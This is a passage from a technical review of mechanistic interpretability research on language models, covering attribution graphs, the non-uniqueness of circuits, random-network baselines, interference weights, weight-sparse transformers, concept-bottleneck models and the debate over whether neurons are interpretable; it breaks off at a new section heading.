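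The replacement is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. It predicted the same next token as the original half the time. For Haiku, the transcoder reproduced the neuron layers with an average normalised error of 21.7%.

When the researchers study a single prompt, they add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoders' outputs and Haiku's. If a layer outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4.2, the error term adds 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns to those Haiku computed on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku for this prompt. But the exact match is little evidence of a good explanation, because nobody can interpret the error terms, and any replacement, however poor, would match after such corrections.

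With the attention choices fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection

A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 adds 0.8 to the next feature's total input. In an attribution graph, every active feature is a node and every influence is an arrow, so even a short prompt may produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

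### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The attribution graph contains both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a two-step path, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features then combine with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin".

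Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

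The swap is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the hypothesis predicted one particular city and the researchers had labelled the features beforehand. It does not show how much the two-step path and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for adding 36 and 59 also has parallel paths. One uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, with features that respond to totals of around 92. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer. As in the networks trained on modular addition, part of the method finds a remainder, since the last digit of the sum is its remainder after dividing by 10.

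The graph includes intermediate features that detect pairs of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. A unit that only adds up what it receives from each number cannot detect "the sum is 5". Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of totals contain the same four contributions. If the unit's total is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

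When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. This fits the account if the model was in effect adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but not always its new value.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

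A failure to find a mechanism is also hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have done so using features that the transcoder missed.

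The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies Haiku's attention patterns, so the graphs show what information moved between words but not why. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads work entirely by changing where other heads attend, so a graph of this kind would leave out their role. Neuronpedia, a platform that generates attribution graphs, reports that the research group OpenMOSS has since added interpretable attention components to the method. The platform offers such graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have also published replications and extensions of the method with researchers from Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

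The transcoder may also produce the right result through different steps from the original model's. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to a single early step, which is much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph omits it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, and found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

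An attribution graph can be inspected, and it is fairly compact after pruning and grouping. Whether it is sufficient to account for the model's output depends on error terms and attention patterns that the graph does not explain. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, so predicting the model's behaviour on another prompt requires guessing whether the same path will be active.

### Many circuits for one network

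A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether either the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network ought to show which one it uses.

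The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also searched the network for two candidate methods and found both, in a total of 159 places. Changing the neurons had exactly the effects that each method predicted.

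The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest did not guarantee a single interpretation, since several could be equally simple.

These results may exaggerate the problem for language models, because XOR has only four possible inputs, which give an observer little evidence for telling explanations apart. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network to compute up to four functions at once, and a language model has to do many things with the same parts. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

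Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and this causes them no problems. But two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one. The Clock and Pizza methods give the same sums, yet they predict different mistakes once researchers cut the network down. Predicting how a model will behave in an untested situation therefore requires the right explanation, or at least a list of those that remain possible.

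Automatic methods for finding circuits in language models are also unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested a widely used family of methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The tasks included completing the sentences about Mary and John. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, found a circuit with each, and measured how far the circuits overlapped:

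overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either

Two circuits of ten connections each that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. The average overlap in the study was 0.56, and the researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the method's settings while keeping the same data could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1. The measure counts every connection equally, so these circuits may share a stable core that it doesn't reveal. The study also did not test circuits traced by hand, such as the one Wang and colleagues found.

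### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a scientist tests 1,000 regions and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even if none of them is responding.

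*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results in AI. Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this untrained network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could predict the sentiment better than chance.

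Correcting for the number of tests, as neuroscientists now do, removes the false correlations. The classifier, however, succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so it can learn which activations go with words like "wonderful" and "awful". Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and others in which circuit-finding methods and even some causal tests produced explanations of random networks.

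The paper's first remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a researcher makes 20 copies, and the trained network gives a stronger result than all of them. If training had made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would have a 1/21 chance of doing so, or just under 5%. The researcher can also randomise only part of the network, such as a single layer to test whether an effect comes from that layer. Many such comparisons take little compute, even for large models.

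The paper calls this a low bar, and it would not have helped with XOR, where thousands of explanations fitted a network that really had learned the task. The paper therefore treats an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and any other explanations that fit equally well.

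One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as comparing a result with a random baseline, are themselves statistical. It also accepts that exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, need not meet the same standard. Attribution graphs are partly exploratory, since Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. The Sacramento result would be hard to get from a random network, which has not learned any capitals. But it supports only one step in one graph and does not rule out other explanations of the rest.

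### Connections that mislead

An attribution graph explains one answer at a time. To explain a model's behaviour in general, researchers would like to read the connections between features directly, as a programmer reads code. Superposition interferes here too. In the example of three features in two dimensions, suppose a later part of the network should respond to A and therefore tests for the arrow (1, 0). B and C then each have a useless connection of −0.5 to that part. With more arrows in the plane, some of these accidental connections would be positive.

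Researchers call such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, so it omits connections between features that never occur together.

Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) showed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* what these connections do in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its neurons and then calculated the strength of all the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

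The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after the token "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections usually outweigh this one, so it has little effect, but whenever it changes the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who looked only at the strongest connections would wrongly conclude that the model predicts "utions" after "IN".

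Turner and colleagues measured a connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A connection's strength predicted neither well. For example, one feature that responds to new lines in computer code depends little on a word's position, even though its strongest positive connections come from positions in the text. A second path through the attention heads almost exactly cancels the effect of position.

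Effectiveness was a better guide, and the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average. Removing the least effective 85% lowered that probability by about 7%.

This still leaves far too many connections to read. In a random sample, nearly half were helpful on average, which implies well over 100 million in the whole model, although many of their effects are tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They doubt that better filtering would help much, and think researchers need to find a different set of features in which the same computation takes fewer connections. Other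 researchers avoid this search by training networks that have few connections from the start.

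## Language models trained with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary language model may add up thousands of inputs, so nobody can briefly describe what it computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these inputs during training. They reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections can do little to spread a concept over many parts of the network or mix several concepts together.

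### Forcing weights to zero

Their models resemble GPT-2 but were trained only on Python code. After every training step, a program keeps the weights farthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. If a table holds 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the program may keep two, it keeps 0.9 and −1.2. The next training step adjusts all four weights, so one that was set to zero can return if it becomes one of the two farthest from zero.

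Training starts with all the weights and usually cuts them to the target number halfway through. The researchers call the resulting models weight-sparse and ordinary ones dense. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network, which made the circuits even smaller.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues used much smaller parts than the attention heads of the GPT-2 name circuit. Their nodes are single neurons and the single numbers that a layer reads or writes, which they call channels. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code, and gave every node an on-off switch. A second round of training, which left the weights alone, set the switches to minimise

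task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of keeping a node. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. The search aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. It begins with two neurons in the earliest neuron layer. One detects an opening mark of either kind, and the other distinguishes the two kinds. With simplified numbers, they respond like this:

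| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

A later attention head carries the answer to the end of the text. An attention head scores each token by multiplying a number from the current position, the query, by a number from that token, the key. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of a third number from each token, the value. In this circuit, the query is constant, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote type.

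Suppose the query is 4 and there are ten tokens besides the opening mark. The mark scores 4 and the others score 0, so the mark's share is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10), or about 85%. The head outputs 0.85 after a double mark and −0.85 after a single one, and the sign of the output makes the model close with the matching mark.

For this one choice, the circuit meets all four requirements for an explanatory mechanism. A reader can inspect every weight in it, it does the task almost perfectly by itself, it fits in a small diagram, and anyone can use it to work out the answer for a new string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that its two neurons and the head's two channels have in the full model, so these parts may also contribute to other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning throughout the training data.

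### A circuit that predicts mistakes

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or, if it is a list inside a list, with two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is above a threshold. An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit gives these results:

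| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar ability. The successful predictions are stronger evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers had no reason to try these inputs until they understood the mechanism.

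The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. The researchers simplified it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers thought the circuit would be hard to find without examples of the task. They examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

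### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, because keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and necessary, because removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. In a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has fewer connections and training has more choice about where to put them. Both the circuits and the predictions improve. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

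Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the hardware that multiplies dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in its units for this, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. One of the team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method guarantees clean interactions between parts, without interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

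Gao and colleagues concluded that this method could not feasibly produce a readable model that matches the most capable systems. They hoped to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights and the extra computing as unsolved problems.

Even unlimited computing might not be enough to explain complex behaviour this way. In a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper itself says that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that some behaviour may have no simple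 description.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Choosing which nodes to disable when searching for a circuit can itself create a behaviour. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she", which the model does do, needed about ten nodes.

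Drori also used a simpler version of the name task from GPT-2. "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". A model could choose the pronoun that fits the first name, or the one that does not fit the second. Both rules work when the sentence names a man and a woman, as every example Drori used for pruning did. If Mia is replaced with Peter, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The full model was right 81% of the time on sentences where both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss were almost always wrong on these sentences.

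Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

These results make a circuit's ability to do the task with few parts weaker evidence that it explains the model. They count less against the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the full model. Drori also set disabled nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. One commenter on the post suggested disabling random or adversarially chosen sets of the unwanted nodes instead of all of them, so that the search could not rely on a convenient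 combination.

### Bridges to dense models

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with a bridge before each attention layer and each neuron layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

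If the bridges work, changing a readable part of the sparse model should have a matching effect on the dense model. The researchers gave the models text with an opening double quotation mark and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have after a single mark. When they passed this change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

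In the second test, the code ended in "return True", so a new line should come next. Lines that begin with words such as "while" end in a colon, and the researchers changed a channel that responds to such lines. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both tests used a four-layer dense model and channels that the researchers had picked by hand. They show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate. They do not settle whether the dense model also processes that information through the same steps.

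Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each dense table of weights W as the product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ A × B

This places a row of new units between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs, as listed in A, and writes to a few outputs, as listed in B. Researchers can then switch units off and search for circuits as before.

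Yan and colleagues replaced single tables in models with up to 27 billion parameters, the size of Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables at once, but the small errors added up, so they had to retrain the nonzero numbers. The method needed less than 1% of the data required to train an equally accurate transcoder, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. However, the main results are counts of connections, and a short list of connections is useful to a person only if the units mean something.

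### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started with a single nonzero weight rather than a task and asked when that weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

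The researchers test each rule with two checks. In the first, called recovery, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this repairs. In the second, called inverse, they restore it everywhere else and take the same measurement, which catches rules that miss many of the places where the weight matters. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If 0.0001 of this increase remains after the first repair, recovery is 90%. If 0.0009 remains after the second, inverse is 10%. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75%, inverse is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

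The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The strictest count includes a weight only if its rule passed reliably across ten separate samples:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
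| Pythia-70m, a dense model (varied text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and a set of stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match any column of its table.

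Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express, since most rules used only one token or its neighbours. For instance, no rule could express "inside an open string", which the quotation circuit depends on.

A successful rule also identifies when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does in those cases. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. This divides the label "detects numbers" into narrower cases, but someone would still have to work out how the rest of the model uses them.

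### Few active neurons

Designers can also limit how many neurons are active at once without reducing the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on their output for each token.

The researchers measured how readable the neurons were by having a language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

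Small groups of these neurons could account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and disabling those 11 cut it to a fifth. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or to a character's name, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough. These circuits are small enough to inspect, but they explain only the neurons' part of each prediction, because the attention heads kept working throughout.

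Researchers can also use a model with readable neurons to test the tools they apply to dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the features they found with what the layer's neurons actually write. The transcoder scored 0.71 on average and the autoencoder 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer's 8,192 neurons, each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones, as superposition predicts.

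### Predictions routed through named concepts

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger language model, with eight billion parameters, that attaches names to part of its calculation. According to *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to training data. It fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always predicting the next one.

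Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, explains the design. Other AI models first labelled the training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". An extra module, placed between the transformer and the output, then splits the transformer's final list of numbers into three parts. One comes from the named concepts, another from a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and the third is a remainder. Each part adds directly to the score of a possible token:

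score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the concept "Risk and Danger" adds 2 to the score of "diversify" at full strength, it adds 1 at an activation of 0.5. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and turning the concept off in the module while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 1.

The design reduces efficiency far less than weight sparsity does. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. In its experiments, adding the concepts reduced efficiency only slightly, and the loss did not grow with model size.

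According to a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the last step, where the concepts' contributions are part of the score. However, those contributions and the remainder add up exactly to the score only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, much as error terms make an attribution graph match its model. During training, Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder to reduce the model's reliance on it. Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction goes through concepts, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high figure could come mainly from unnamed ones.

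Guide Labs tested the concepts' names by showing people lists of words typical of the text that carried a given label and asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted. The model's labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. These ratings show that the names suit the text, but not that a concept inside the model carries only what its name suggests. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but its name would mislead. The labels used in training were also imperfect. An AI judge rated how well the labelling program's choices fitted new text, and they averaged 2.94 out of 5.

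Steerling's concepts therefore accurately represent the arithmetic behind a score, but their names are plausible and unproven. A person can inspect the contributions to an answer and predict how editing one in the module will change the score. But the module holds only about 4% of the model's parameters. The transformer before it determines how active each concept will be, and Guide Labs does not claim to explain how it does so.

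## The dispute over readable neurons in large models

Researchers train language models with few connections because they expect the neurons of an ordinary model to be too muddled to read. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped to establish this view, but he challenged it in October 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in large models have one recognisable job, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study neurons directly instead of training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

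### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Doubts about neurons go back to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) used this example to argue that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features was superposition, which left little hope of reading neurons directly. If unrelated features share a neuron merely because they rarely interfere, the grouping is largely arbitrary, and knowing that a neuron responds to cats would tell a reader almost nothing about what else it responds to.

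Cammarata now thinks he and others misread the well-known examples from image networks. In one, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car detector seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a particular combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. That would require a later neuron to read the combination, and Cammarata says none does. He knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example of such storage.

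He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had seemed readable, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons unreadable, each neuron in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds.

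Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related as well, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

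With enough steps in between, though, a person can connect almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, both have two bright, round shapes side by side. The hypothesis is testable because it also predicts that the intermediate steps will appear during training before the later ones. Cammarata reports that this holds everywhere he has looked. But even a correct history doesn't make the neuron's later responses predictable from what it first detected, since nobody who knew only that it detects "iy" would expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

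### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns neuron poles, the name Goodfire's researchers give to the positive and negative sides of a neuron. A neuron in most recent language models calculates two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value. It applies a smooth function to the gate and multiplies the result by the up value. A gate of 3 becomes about 2.9, so an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. These two activations have opposite effects on the rest of the model, and the researchers judge each pole separately.

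Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with one main job at each pole would be lower, at about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if the two poles were independent. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could differ.

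The figures from 2023 were much lower. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure progress on any one scale.

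The dispute depends largely on what counts as one job for a neuron. Text that strongly activates one of Qwen's neurons is about the *Titanic*, but text that weakly activates it may be about other voyages or steam engines. A strict judge could count these as several jobs, and a lenient one as a single job. Goodfire's tool also listed apparently unrelated jobs for this neuron. On inspection, the neuron was often responding because the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

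Corrections like this are reasonable, but they can bias the total. If researchers re-examine only the neurons that seem to have failed, the share of readable neurons can only rise. To avoid this bias, they would need to check the apparent successes just as closely. Cammarata himself advises against relying too heavily on the figure, and says he kept it in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

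### Three tests of neurons

Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a small component called a router to select a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these neurons matter at once. For each token, the selected experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. A starting loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, which would lower the probability of the right token by about 6% on average.

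A 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it seems to. Bushnaq (2024) made this point about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Inserting one into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Goodfire's result is probably much milder. If ten times as much training compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 2.9% rise would leave the model about as good as one trained with slightly more than half the compute.

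Next, the researchers examined how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the occasions on which it was active by these connections, calling each group a mode. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. This method relies less on a reader's judgment of which passages belong together, because two passages that look unrelated can share a mode if the network processes them in the same way.

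Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model used the description to estimate a strongly active neuron's activation token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
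- Agents used the description to write new text that made the neuron more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Colorado from passages about cooking, but passages about Utah would be a harder test. A judge that is right 95% of the time can also be wrong about most of the passages it picks out if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of both the active and the inactive ones. The judge would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495, so only 16% of the passages it picked would be correct.

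The third test is harder to pass by luck, since an agent with a wrong description would probably write text that doesn't activate the neuron. Passing it shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but the description may still be incomplete. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results depend on. People most need an explanation when a model does something unfamiliar, so the forum post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It also suggests a minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. A description of the Colorado neuron might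 fail this standard, because anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado.

### What a neuron adds

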